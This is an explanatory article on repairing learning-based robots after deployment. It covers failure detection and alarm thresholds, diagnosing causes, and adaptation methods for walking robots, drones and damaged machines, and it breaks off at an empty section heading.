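# Repairing robots after deployment: online adaptation, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on real-world data

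## What it means to repair a robot that learned its behaviour

Repairing a deployed robot means changing it so that an observed failure stops recurring. If engineers wrote the robot's behaviour by hand, this is ordinary debugging. Many newer robots learn their behaviour from examples instead, which makes repairing them rather different.

Take a robot that folds T-shirts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, gave a two-armed machine at the company Physical Intelligence a single orange shirt, spread flat on a table in a position that tended to trip it up. The robot had 200 seconds to fold the shirt correctly, with the collar centred and facing up. Often the collar ended up facing down. (Practice cured this: after two rounds of 600 recorded attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.)

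A neural network moves the robot's arms, so no single line of code turns the collar over. The part of the network that interprets images and text has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the part that produces the movements has 860 million more. Nobody knows which parameters to change to fix the collar, and because the robot uses the same ones for every task, a change that worked might well make it worse at folding shorts. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) counts the opacity of such networks among the main obstacles to working out why a robot failed and to debugging it systematically. People can instead change the examples the network trains on, the signal that marks which attempts went well, extra components that adjust its output, or the hardware.

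### How the robot came to behave as it does

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into what it does. The shirt-folding policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build a VLA by starting with a model that has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, then training it further to produce movements (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*).

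Most of that further training is imitation learning. A person demonstrates a task by steering the robot through it by remote control, and training adjusts the parameters until the policy's output in each recorded situation is close to what the person did. The Physical Intelligence model was first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is the same kind of training on a smaller, targeted set of data. Several of the projects that Kadam and Parsa survey needed only about 50 demonstrations for a new task.

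A modern policy usually outputs a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. The model used in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) produces 50 actions at once, enough for one second of movement. The robot typically carries out only the first portion (20 actions, say) before it checks its cameras again and plans a new chunk. During those 0.4 seconds, it cannot react to anything in the camera images. Chunks make motion smoother and reduce the build-up of small errors, but if a grip goes wrong early in a chunk, the robot cannot correct it until the next camera check.

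Fine-tuning the shirt-folder on 50 demonstrations of collar-up folds might be enough, but demonstrations only show what a skilled person does, starting from the situations that skilled people get into. The robot's own recorded attempts (its rollouts) contain the situations it needs to handle. However, as Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) points out, training the policy to copy them would teach it to keep making the same mistakes. Training therefore also needs some way to mark which parts of an attempt were worth copying.

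### Reward, value, critic and advantage

Reinforcement learning supplies those marks through a reward, a number that measures how well an attempt went. Xu and colleagues use about the simplest reward possible. A person watches and labels the end of each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.

It is hard to tell from a single score at the end of a task which movement caused a failure. In an example from Physical Intelligence, a robot making espresso picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at a bad angle and later struggles to fit it into the machine. The bad grasp caused the problem, but it only became apparent at the insertion. Tracing outcomes back to the actions that caused them is called credit assignment. The standard tool for it is a value function, a learned estimate of how well the task will turn out from the present situation. In chess, this would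 be the chance of winning from the current board. A critic is similar, but it estimates how well the task will turn out if the robot takes a given action in the present situation.

Some invented numbers for the shirt may help. Suppose the shirt lies flat, the reward is 1 for a correct fold and 0 otherwise, and the policy begins in one of two ways. Half the time it grips the shoulders, and 9 in 10 of those attempts end well. The other half it grips the hem, and only 3 in 10 do. An accurate critic then gives the shoulder grip 0.9 and the hem grip 0.3. The value of the situation is the average over what the policy actually does:

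0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The advantage of an action is the critic's number minus the value, or A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where s is the situation and a is the action. The shoulder grip has an advantage of +0.3 and the hem grip −0.3. Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely.

Two things about the example carry over to real systems. A hem grip that happens to end in a good fold still has a negative advantage, so one lucky attempt does not make it a good idea. And advantage is relative to the policy's current habits: once the robot always grips the shoulders, the value rises to 0.9 and the advantage of the shoulder grip falls to zero, though the grip is as good as it ever was. (In practice nobody hands the robot the 0.9 and the 0.3. A network estimates them from recorded attempts, and where there are few recordings the estimates can be badly off.)

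### Why failures appear after deployment

A policy can pass all its developers' tests and still fail in its first week of work. The most general reason is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions the policy trained on and those it meets in use. Kadam and Parsa report results from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. Two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard version but drop to 0% when the objects sit slightly away from their training positions. In a separate set of tests, a changed camera view or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. These results come from simulation, and OpenVLA and π0 date from 2024. A later model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, but that is far too low for a robot working in a home.

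Wear and damage change the conditions a policy works under by changing the robot itself. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately disturbed the joints of robots doing four precise tasks, such as capping a marker. Average success was 88.8% on well-calibrated hardware. It fell to 7.5% when each joint settled a fixed distance from where the policy had sent it. When the joint sensors had the wrong zero point, it fell to 5.0%, even though the robot got up to six tries at each task. The sensor fault is harder to detect because the sensor's error exactly cancels the arm's error. The joint readings look normal, and only the cameras can show that the arm is in the wrong place.

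The researchers chose those disturbances, so the percentages measure how sensitive the policy is, not how often joints drift in service. In a second test, closer to ordinary use, the same group moved a policy to two new workstations without calibrating them, and its success rate fell from 95% to 70% on one and to 10% on the other. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) saw a milder drop in *Physical Atari*, where a robot plays video games by moving a real joystick. A policy that had learned on one robot did worse on another of identical build, for example narrowly missing the ball in Pong. They also report that screws worked loose, plastic gears in the motors wore down, and then the joystick wore out because the robot moved it more roughly than people do.

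Robots also encounter rare cases. For example, flattened cardboard boxes sometimes stick together, so a box-folding robot picks up several and has to put the extras back. Developers can add that case to the training data once they have seen it, but Agia argues that everyday environments vary and change so much that any deployed robot will eventually encounter something its data did not prepare it for, however large the dataset. This seems right, and it is the main argument for treating repair as a permanent activity.

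Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. If the robot misplaces its gripper slightly, it ends up in a situation a little unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to make a larger mistake that takes it even further from that data. To make an espresso, for example, the robot must grind the beans, tamp them, lock the portafilter in, fetch a cup and serve, and an error at the grinder can ruin the serving.

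### The repair cycle

These causes can produce the same symptom. A missed grasp may come from an unfamiliar object, a tilted camera, a worn joint or a bad habit in the policy, and each calls for a different response. Repair therefore has an order, and most of the steps are not training:

1. Notice that the robot failed, or is about to.
2. Diagnose the cause. This depends on what the robot recorded. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping the observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software configuration, any human intervention and the verified outcome.
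3. Choose what to change. A loose camera mount needs a technician and a recalibration. Repeated failure on a new shape of bottle cap, which the cameras see correctly, may justify new demonstrations or a revised policy.
4. Make the change.
5. Test it with fresh physical trials, on the conditions that caused the failure and also on tasks that already worked, because training on new data can erase old skills.
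6. Release the new version, and keep the old one so that operators can go back to it.
7. Watch the robot at work, in case the fix does not hold or has broken something else.

When retraining is easy, a team may skip diagnosis and leave a hardware fault in place. If the team retrains the policy on images from the tilted camera and the robot starts working again, the policy may now depend on the tilt and fail the next time somebody tightens the mount. The loose mount is also harder to find once the policy compensates for it.

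Testing and release should also be separate decisions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of robots that improve from their own experience, singles out a system called RegenHarness for distinguishing between a proposed modification, verified physical progress and a released version. RegenHarness checks for regressions (cases that worked before the update and fail after it) and can roll back to an earlier version.

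### Temporary adaptation and lasting change

Some adjustments rescue the attempt in progress and then disappear. A robot might notice the collar facing down, unfold the shirt and start over, and then do precisely the same with the next shirt. Han and colleagues give this a label, L0: feedback changes the current attempt or episode, and the robot discards the adapted state at a declared reset. At level L1, experience produces a capability that the robot keeps and that benefits later, independent attempts. (Two higher levels, L2 and L3, concern systems that revise their own learning procedures.)

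Their L0-style examples include RoboMonkey, which samples several candidate actions and checks them before acting, and CycleVLA, which predicts failure at the boundary between subtasks and backs up. Both can raise the success rate every day without improving the underlying policy. If the aim is to stop the failure from recurring, an L0 adjustment counts as coping, and a repair requires at least L1.

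In the survey, L1 depends on whether the benefit survives the reset. L1 is not the same as retraining, because the survey explicitly declines to tie its levels to weights, memory or code. A claim that a robot "adapted" therefore means little unless it specifies what the reset erases. In the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, for example, the robot condenses its failed trials into a small set of numbers, which steer the policy to compensate for its crooked joints without changing the main model. The benefit persists when the researchers return the scene to its starting state between trials, but would be lost if they also erased the stored numbers.

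### Success rate and throughput

Whether a repair worked also depends on the metric. Success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Throughput is the number of tasks the robot completes per hour, so it combines reliability with speed.

Success rate and throughput don't always improve together. When Amin and colleagues trained their robot on ordinary T-shirts and shorts, one round of practice raised the success rate above 90% and a second added little, but throughput grew by about 50% over both rounds. The second round would have seemed a waste of time to anyone looking only at the success rate. With cardboard boxes, the robot succeeded more often after the first round but finished fewer boxes per hour, and only after the second did throughput reach about twice its starting level. The two measures aren't fully independent, since each task has a time limit (600 seconds for a box) and most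 box failures came from running out of time. The training reward also subtracts one point for every time step and a large penalty for failing, so a slow success scores worse than a quick one.

Throughput can also mislead, because it doesn't count failures. A robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 90% of them completes 18 tasks, while one that makes 30 attempts and succeeds in 80% completes 24. The second robot has higher throughput, but it fails six times an hour instead of twice. That may be acceptable for folding T-shirts, where a bad fold wastes a few minutes, but it probably isn't for carrying hot coffee.

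## Noticing a failure, finding its cause and choosing what to change

Nobody watches most of what a working robot does, so it needs a failure detector. This program runs alongside the policy and scores how likely the current attempt is to fail. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot can stop, back up or call a person. Engineers can also use the alarms later to find recordings worth studying.

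### What detectors measure

Robots often fail in situations unlike their training data, so one way to predict failure is to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, do this with two small neural networks in a detector called FIPER. One network has random parameters that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. The score is the difference between the two outputs, which is small for familiar observations and grows for unfamiliar ones.

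A robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar situation. A new tablecloth, for example, may raise the score even though the robot folds the shirt well. FIPER therefore also measures disagreement between the actions a policy might take. The policies it monitors generate actions partly at random, so it can sample many action chunks from the same situation and compare them. It uses entropy, which stays low when the samples form a few tight clusters and rises when they scatter. Measuring only their spread would be misleading, because paths to the left and right of an obstacle are far apart even though both may be reasonable. FIPER raises an alarm only if both unfamiliarity and disagreement stay high over a short window.

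Sampling from a large VLA takes a lot of computation. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement with almost no extra computation by comparing each plan with the one before it. If a robot plans 50 actions and carries out 20, the other 30 overlap with its next plan. A policy whose plans keep disagreeing where they overlap is likely to fail. VLA-FAIL combines this with a measure of unfamiliarity and adds about 1 millisecond to the 77 that one of the tested models needs to produce a chunk. It can miss failures in which the plans stay consistent, such as when the robot stops halfway or ignores the instruction.

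A team that has recorded failures as well as successes can train a classifier to separate them. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the VLA's internal features as the classifier's input. These are the numbers the network computes just before it outputs an action. In one simulated benchmark, the features from failing runs of quite different tasks clustered together, which suggested that one classifier could detect failures in many tasks.

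The training labels cover whole runs, and this causes a problem. A robot that drops a carrot beside the bowl picked it up correctly first, so labelling every step of the run as a failure teaches the classifier that good grasps are bad. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train on comparisons instead. The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful one, and within a failed run the scores after the sharpest jump must exceed those before it. The classifier thus has to work out for itself where the trouble began. (Some labels are also simply wrong, which harms policies trained on them as well as detectors.)

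Failed runs may be scarce or dangerous to collect. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that needs only successful ones. It uses the VLA's features to estimate what fraction of the task remains, and compares that with the fraction that should remain by now. If successful runs last 40 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 20 seconds, so an estimate of 0.8 puts the robot 0.3 behind schedule. This method takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it will presumably also flag robots that are merely slow.

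All these methods assess the present situation, while *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts failures. Its detector first learns to recognise failure from camera images. Another network then uses the current situation and the proposed chunk of actions to predict the detector's summary of the image after those actions. If the predicted summary looks like failure, the system raises an alarm before the robot moves.

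Finally, a vision-language model can watch the video and judge whether the task is going well. This is the natural way to catch a robot that confidently does the wrong task, and Seligmann and colleagues suggest it for that purpose, but it is slow. In a simulated comparison by Park and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters took 2.3 seconds per step, while their own classifier took a thousandth of a second and was also more accurate (0.84 against 0.71, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). They tested only one fairly small model, and they counted a whole run as a failure if the model judged any single frame to be one. A larger model with a less strict rule might well do better, but it would probably still be too slow to stop a bad grasp.

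### Accuracy and warning time

Two measures of accuracy are common. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. On both measures, random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1, but only balanced accuracy depends on the threshold for flagging a run.

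Gu and colleagues ran a VLA on 13 real tasks, from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They trained the classifier on ten tasks and held back three. Its AUC was 0.87 on new runs of the ten training tasks but only 0.64 on the other three. Park and colleagues did much better on a different real robot, with balanced accuracies of 0.91 and 0.97 on two groups of unseen tasks. Part of the improvement comes from the method, since SAFE's classifier scored only 0.80 and 0.88 on the same unseen tasks, but the choice of tasks matters too. Gu and colleagues suspect that their 13 tasks were so varied that the failures had little in common, so training a detector on dropped cubes, for example, may not help it recognize failures with cloth.

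Detectors of unfamiliarity are affected more by new tasks. In 600 simulated runs that Bhardwaj and colleagues used to compare methods, the AUC of FIPER's unfamiliarity measure fell from 0.87 to 0.66 on new tasks. SAFE's classifier fell only from 0.93 to 0.90, though it had the advantage of training on 300 failed runs. The progress detector reached an AUC of 0.78 on six real tasks.

In simulated tests, the length of a run can also reveal whether it failed. The LIBERO simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a failure detector that only counted seconds would score perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by cutting every run of a task to the length of the shortest.

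An accurate warning is of little use if it comes after the robot has failed. In tests on three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, and its correct alarms came, on average, 30% of the way through the maximum run length. Liu and colleagues later tested several detectors on OpenVLA in simulation, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. FIPER was slightly more accurate than ReAP (0.81 against 0.77), but its average alarm came 81% of the way through the run, against 33% for ReAP.

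ReAP's early warnings came with more false alarms. The published averages imply that it flagged about 27% of successful runs, compared with about 7% for FIPER. This tradeoff is almost invisible in a single accuracy figure.

With one model in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. The classifier may have learned only which starting positions are difficult. Such an early warning is still useful, since a person could rearrange the objects, but it is different from spotting a mistake.

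### Setting the alarm threshold

A detector's score has no natural unit, so somebody must decide how high is too high. Most of these projects use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from a set of successful runs. Its simplest version goes like this, for a team that will accept false alarms on 5% of successful runs:

1. Collect some successful runs that played no part in training the detector. Say there are 20.
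2. Compute the score throughout each run and keep only its peak.
3. Sort the 20 peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply one more than the number of runs by 0.95 and round up. Here 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the 20th peak, the highest of them all.
5. Raise an alarm whenever a later run's score goes above that threshold.

The reasoning behind step 4 is that if the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the first 20, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is the highest is therefore 1 in 21, or 4.8%. This holds however the detector works and whatever its scores look like, which is the method's main attraction.

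Scores often drift during a normal run, so a fixed threshold can be too strict late in a task and too lax early on. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek therefore vary the threshold over time. They compute the average score of successful runs at each moment and add a margin wide enough that the desired share of runs stays below the threshold throughout.

The guarantee limits only how often the alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded. It sets no minimum share of failures that the detector must catch, so a detector that always outputs zero satisfies it. The 4.8% is an average over all the sets of 20 runs the team might have collected. With this rule, about one set in eight gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

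A small calibration set can also make the alarm miss failures. When the threshold is the highest of 20 peaks, one odd run can raise it so far that almost nothing triggers an alarm. Seligmann and colleagues, who calibrated on 20 runs, warn of this. Their unfamiliarity measure, used alone, caught 3% of failures in one combination of task and model and 1% in another, but more than 85% in several others. The only real solution is to calibrate on more runs. Under this rule, a 5% limit needs at least 19 successful runs, and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

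When two failure detectors are combined, the false alarm rate depends on the rule for combining them. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals cross their thresholds, so it can't raise more false alarms than either signal would alone. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold, so limiting each signal to a 5% false alarm rate only limits the combination to 10%. On five of its real tasks, VLA-FAIL's combined detector caught between 52% and 100% of failures, depending on the task and the model, and raised false alarms on 0% to 33% of successful runs.

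### How distribution shift breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument fails when the new run comes from different conditions than the calibration runs. If a team calibrates in the morning and the afternoon sun raises every score a little, successful afternoon runs will cross the threshold more than 5% of the time, and the method has no way to detect this.

Gu and colleagues set their thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen level on three of five benchmarks. Römer and colleagues set false-alarm limits between 1% and 10%, yet the two versions of FIPER that carry the guarantee flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs on average. Their tests deliberately included altered objects and positions, which probably explains most of the excess. The version with the best overall score used a simpler threshold with no guarantee. It caught 91% of failures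 but flagged about 35% of successful runs.

A failure detector matters most when conditions have changed, which is also when its threshold is least reliable. Repairing a policy by fine-tuning also changes its internal features, so a threshold set for the old version may be wrong for the new one. Teams should recalibrate the detector after every update, and it seems sensible to keep checking a sample of runs where it raised no alarm.

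### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Take 1,000 runs of a robot that fails 2% of the time, with a detector that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes:

- 20 runs fail, and the detector catches 18 of them.
- 980 runs succeed, and the detector flags 49 of them anyway.
- Of the 67 alarms, 49 are false, which is 73%.

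Laboratory tests hide this because they contain so many failures. By design, half of the runs in SAFE's real-robot test were failures. If 40% of runs failed, the same imaginary detector would produce 360 correct alarms and 30 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be false. For a detector with the rates that ReAP showed on OpenVLA, about 94% of alarms would be false on the robot that fails 2% of the time.

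Whether it is acceptable for 73% of alarms to be false depends on what happens after each alarm. If a person glances at a video for ten seconds, checking 67 alarms is far less work than watching 1,000 runs. If each alarm stops a production line for five minutes, the 49 false ones stop it for about four hours in total. For at least half the alarms to be genuine, the team would have to reduce false alarms to about 1.8% of successful runs without missing more failures. This gets harder as a robot becomes more reliable, because failures become rarer while each successful run remains just as likely to trigger a false alarm.

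### Finding the first wrong step

Once engineers know that a run failed, they need to find where it started to go wrong, which can be hard to pin down. Gu and colleagues asked people to mark the moment of failure in recorded videos. That moment is easy to identify when an object breaks, but a robot that freezes may still recover, and one that keeps missing a grasp has no single moment of failure. The researchers told annotators to choose the point at which they would have taken over from the robot. Some runs looked fine until time ran out, and the annotators marked the end of those. Seligmann and colleagues go further and call the choice of a failure point fundamentally arbitrary when the robot may retry.

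Detectors can provide a first guess at when a failure began. Park and colleagues take the sharpest rise in the detector's score as the onset. They report that it lies close to the onset that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, marked on videos of the same runs, and that training with the model's onsets instead gave similar results. A reviewer could start from the rise in the score rather than from the beginning of the recording.

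Even when the onset is known, the cause may have come earlier. In the espresso example, the score might not jump until the insertion, so a reviewer who starts there has to look further back to find the bad grasp.

Vision-language models can now write a fuller account of a failure. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first cuts each failed run into short intervals in which the robot interacts with an object. It places timestamped frames from a fixed camera and a wrist camera side by side, and adds views of the scene at the start and end. The model checks these in order for the earliest failure that the images support. It records the time, the objects involved, the failed subtask, the type of failure, the conditions that seem to matter, the frames used as evidence and a confidence level. F4R then uses this record to rebuild the scene in simulation and train there.

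The detection figures above don't measure the accuracy of such diagnoses, because a detector can correctly flag a failing run without identifying the cause. The success rate of the repaired policy is only indirect evidence, since training on varied versions of a scene may help even if the diagnosis was wrong. A direct test would introduce known faults, much as Zhang and colleagues disturbed their robots' joints, and count how often the diagnosis was correct. A team that lacks such a count for its own robots should treat an automatic diagnosis as a suggestion to check, even if it is stated confidently.

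### Telling the causes apart

Video alone often can't show which of the possible causes made the robot miss a grasp. F4R's diagnosis, for instance, uses images and the written instruction, without joint readings or motor commands. A few simple experiments can distinguish the causes better than more footage can.

Running the same policy on another robot of the same build can test for a hardware fault. If only the original robot fails, its hardware is the likely source. A scripted movement to a marked point also helps, but an outside camera should measure the robot's position, because the readings of a miscalibrated joint sensor look normal.

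To test for a perception error, engineers can change what the cameras see while keeping the task the same. They can swap the unfamiliar cup for one from the training data, or restore the old lighting. If the robot recovers, it has the skill and the new images caused the failure.

Having a person steer the robot by remote control, using only the robot's cameras, can show whether the policy is the problem. If the person succeeds, the hardware and images are good enough for the task, so the fault lies in the policy. If the person also fails, more training data from the same setup is unlikely to help. A policy that succeeds in six out of ten attempts from the same starting position has the skill but performs it unreliably, while one that never succeeds may need a person to demonstrate the task.

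When a task is badly specified, a robot can appear competent while doing the wrong thing. It may move smoothly and finish, but put the cup beside the plate when the person wanted it on the plate. The quickest test is to reword the instruction. If a clearer instruction fixes the result, the policy did not need changing, but if the robot ignores even a clear instruction, the policy is at fault. These are the failures that detectors based on features and plans are most likely to miss, so user reports matter more here than alarms.

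A failure can have more than one cause. A slightly worn joint may cause no problems until the robot lifts a heavier cup, and then both the joint and the training data contribute to the failure. As with the tilted camera, it usually makes sense to fix the hardware before retraining.

### From cause to remedy

The table matches each likely cause with the evidence for it and the remedy to try first.

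| Likely cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Worn joint, loose camera or poor calibration | One robot fails where others of the same build succeed | Mend or recalibrate the hardware |
| Small offset or a passing change in the scene | A slight correction or a second attempt succeeds | Adapt on the spot |
| Missing skill | A person succeeds through the robot's own cameras, but the policy never does | Collect corrections |
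| Unreliable skill, often at one precise step | The same starting position sometimes leads to success and sometimes to failure | Practise by reinforcement learning |
| Perception errors with many new objects or places | Familiar objects or the old lighting restore success, and several robots have the same trouble | Retrain on broader data |
| Badly specified task | A clearer instruction changes the result | Rewrite the instruction or the definition of success |
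| Unknown cause, or a dangerous failure with no remedy yet | The failure keeps returning under recognisable conditions | Restrict use |

Restricting use can also accompany any of the other remedies. If a robot spills hot coffee, it can stop serving coffee immediately while engineers look for the cause.

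## Adapting during the task without retraining the model

A robot dog that steps onto an oily floor has well under a second to change how it walks. That is too little time to collect demonstrations, and practising is risky because a fall may break the robot, so it has to rely on something its designers prepared in advance. Researchers first developed such methods for walking robots, drones and damaged machines, and recent projects apply similar ideas to VLAs. Most of these adjustments are lost at the next reset, so they keep a robot working but don't necessarily repair it.

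### Estimating hidden conditions from recent motion

A walking robot usually can't measure the friction under its feet or the weight on its back, but both affect how its legs respond to commands. If the robot commands a knee bend of 10 degrees and the knee bends only 7, something is resisting. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used such mismatches between command and movement to build Rapid Motor Adaptation for a 12 kg four-legged robot that walks without cameras.

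Training takes place entirely in simulation, where the hidden conditions are known, and has two stages. In the first stage, one network compresses 17 numbers describing the conditions (such as the load, the strength of each motor and the friction) into 8. The walking policy takes as input those 8 numbers, the current state of the joints and feet, and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together. In the second stage, an adaptation module learns to estimate the same 8 numbers from the last half second of states and actions, with the simulator supplying the correct values. During this stage, the simulated robot walks using the module's imperfect estimates, so the training data includes stumbles.

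On the real robot, the module updates the 8 numbers ten times a second, and the policy outputs 12 target joint angles a hundred times a second. No network weights change. When the robot walked onto oily plastic with plastic-wrapped feet, two of the numbers shifted as it began to slip, and they stayed shifted after it recovered its stride. The robot crossed successfully in 90% of runs.

In simulated tests, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with the module and 52.1% without it. Giving the policy the true 8 numbers raised success only to 76.2%, so the module's estimates were nearly as useful as the true values. A version that estimated the 17 physical quantities directly succeeded 56.5% of the time. Different combinations of load and friction can produce the same motion, so their exact values are hard to infer, and the robot can respond correctly without them. Because it has no cameras,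 the robot detects a downward stair only after stepping off it, and it sometimes fell on the way down.

Half a second of motion may not be enough to recognise a larger change, such as a broken leg. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended the memory to up to 18 seconds. They trained one policy on thousands of simulated situations with randomly generated legged and wheeled robots, and let it make several attempts in a row without clearing its memory. The reward covered all the attempts, so the policy could increase its reward by using information from an early fall to walk better later. In this approach, called adaptation from context, the weights stay fixed and the network's response changes because its input includes more history.

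The researchers tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten robot designs it had not trained on, scoring how far each robot got towards a goal. It averaged 0.96 out of 1, or 0.98 after a five-second warm-up. A policy that was given each robot's dimensions but had a short memory scored 0.78. When the researchers locked a knee on a real four-legged robot, LocoFormer switched to walking on three legs, although its training had not included locked knees. Learning from a fall is only useful if the robot still works afterwards, and a fall may break a heavy humanoid.

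### Adjusting a few coefficients in flight

Adaptive control is an older approach that starts from the equations of motion. Engineers write down the physics they know, leave some coefficients open, and have the controller estimate these continuously. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined this with a neural network to keep a drone on course in wind. Their model of the wind's force on the drone is

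f ≈ φ(q, v) a

where q is the drone's position and orientation, v is how fast these are changing, φ is a set of features that the network computes from them, and a is a list of 12 coefficients that say how to mix the features. The network learned φ from 12 minutes of flight in six wind speeds. During training, a second network tried to guess the wind speed from the features, and φ incurred a penalty whenever it could. This pushed the information about the wind into the coefficients, which are quick to change.

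In flight, the controller measures y, the force left over after accounting for the known physics, and updates its estimate â of the coefficients:

dâ/dt = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s

The first term slowly pulls every coefficient back towards zero. The middle term reduces the gap between the predicted force φâ and the measured force y. In the last term, s combines the position and velocity errors, so if the drone strays to the right, the estimated push to the right increases. P sets how quickly each coefficient can change, and R sets how much to discount noisy measurements. The controller subtracts φâ from the force it commands to cancel the estimated wind force. This runs 50 times a second on a credit-card-sized computer.

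The drone flew a figure of eight in winds of up to 43.6 km/h, about twice the strongest wind in the training data. At that wind speed, its average error was 8.7 cm, compared with 21.6 cm for a conventional controller and 10.1 cm for the best existing adaptive controller in the test. When the features φ were learned on a different, smaller drone, the error was 9.4 cm, so they did not have to be specific to one machine.

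O'Connell and colleagues also prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is below a limit. This limit is higher if the features fit the real forces badly, the sensors are noisy, the wind changes quickly, or λ is large. Few other methods of adapting a trained robot have such a guarantee, but this one assumes that the drone obeys the equations in the model.

### How adaptation can make things worse

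An adaptive controller can track well while its coefficients are badly wrong. Suppose a drone's controller predicts wind force as a weighted sum of two features, which both equal 1 in straight flight. The true coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, so the force is 1. Coefficients of 5 and −4 also predict a force of 1, so the controller cannot distinguish the two pairs using measurements from straight flight. Sensor noise can therefore make the estimates drift slowly and unnoticed from the first pair to the second. If the drone then turns and the features become 1 and −1, the true force is 0 but the controller predicts 9.

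Engineers call this parameter drift, and it happens when the robot's motion carries too little information to determine every coefficient. One remedy is to add deliberate wobbles to the path, but O'Connell and colleagues point out that this makes the tracking worse. Using only a few well-chosen features helps, and so does the −λâ term, which pulls coefficients back towards zero when the data do not support them. It also pulls correct coefficients towards zero, so a larger λ raises the limit on the error.

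A second danger is instability from unmodelled dynamics, meaning physical effects that the equations leave out. Structures bend, motors take time to respond, and on this drone computation and communication alone added 15 to 30 milliseconds of delay. A late correction can push in the wrong direction and make the drone wobble. If the controller responds by correcting harder, the wobble grows.

An adaptive control system contributed to the loss of an X-15, an American rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. The system, the MH-96, adjusted its own gain, which is how far it moved the control surfaces in response to a given error. The gain should be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, and low in dense air. After an electrical disturbance during the climb, the plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered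 from the spin, but the control system then entered a sustained pitching oscillation that prevented it from lowering the gain as the air rapidly thickened. The plane broke up and Adams was killed. The accident board also cited distraction, a misread instrument display and possible vertigo.

### Searching a repertoire after damage

A robot that loses a leg may need a quite different gait, rather than an adjustment to its old one. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) prepared a six-legged robot for this by giving it a map of about 13,000 gaits. The map sorts gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, and stores the fastest one found for each combination. Building the map takes millions of simulated trials, but it only has to be done once for each robot design.

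When the robot senses that it has slowed down, it runs this loop:

1. Pick a gait from the map, balancing high predicted speed against uncertainty about the prediction.
2. Walk with it briefly and measure the speed with the onboard depth camera.
3. Update the prediction for that gait, and also for similar gaits, since they will probably suffer from the same damage.
4. Stop if a tested gait is faster than 90% of the best speed the map still predicts. Otherwise, repeat.

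Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for the first gait, but the gait reaches only 0.10. The robot lowers its predictions for that family of gaits and tries a different gait. If a later gait reaches 0.22 and the best remaining prediction is 0.24, the search ends because 0.22 is more than 90% of 0.24.

In separate tests, the researchers shortened one leg, cut the power to one, removed one, and removed two. The robot found a new gait in a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials, and 90% of recoveries took between 24 and 134 seconds. A standard hand-designed gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but the damaged robot at only about 0.04. The new gaits moved the damaged robot at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, and it was slowest with two legs missing. A robotic arm with eight joints recovered from 14 kinds of damage, always within two minutes.

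The robot adapts without diagnosing the damage, which is an advantage because diagnosis can be hard, but someone still has to find the damage and repair it. The method also needs a quick way to score each trial and a repertoire that contains a suitable behavior. Walking speed is easy to measure, and a bad gait usually wastes only a few seconds. Testing eight ways to carry a full cup of coffee would be much less practical, because any failed trial could spill it.

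### Adapting a vision-language-action model

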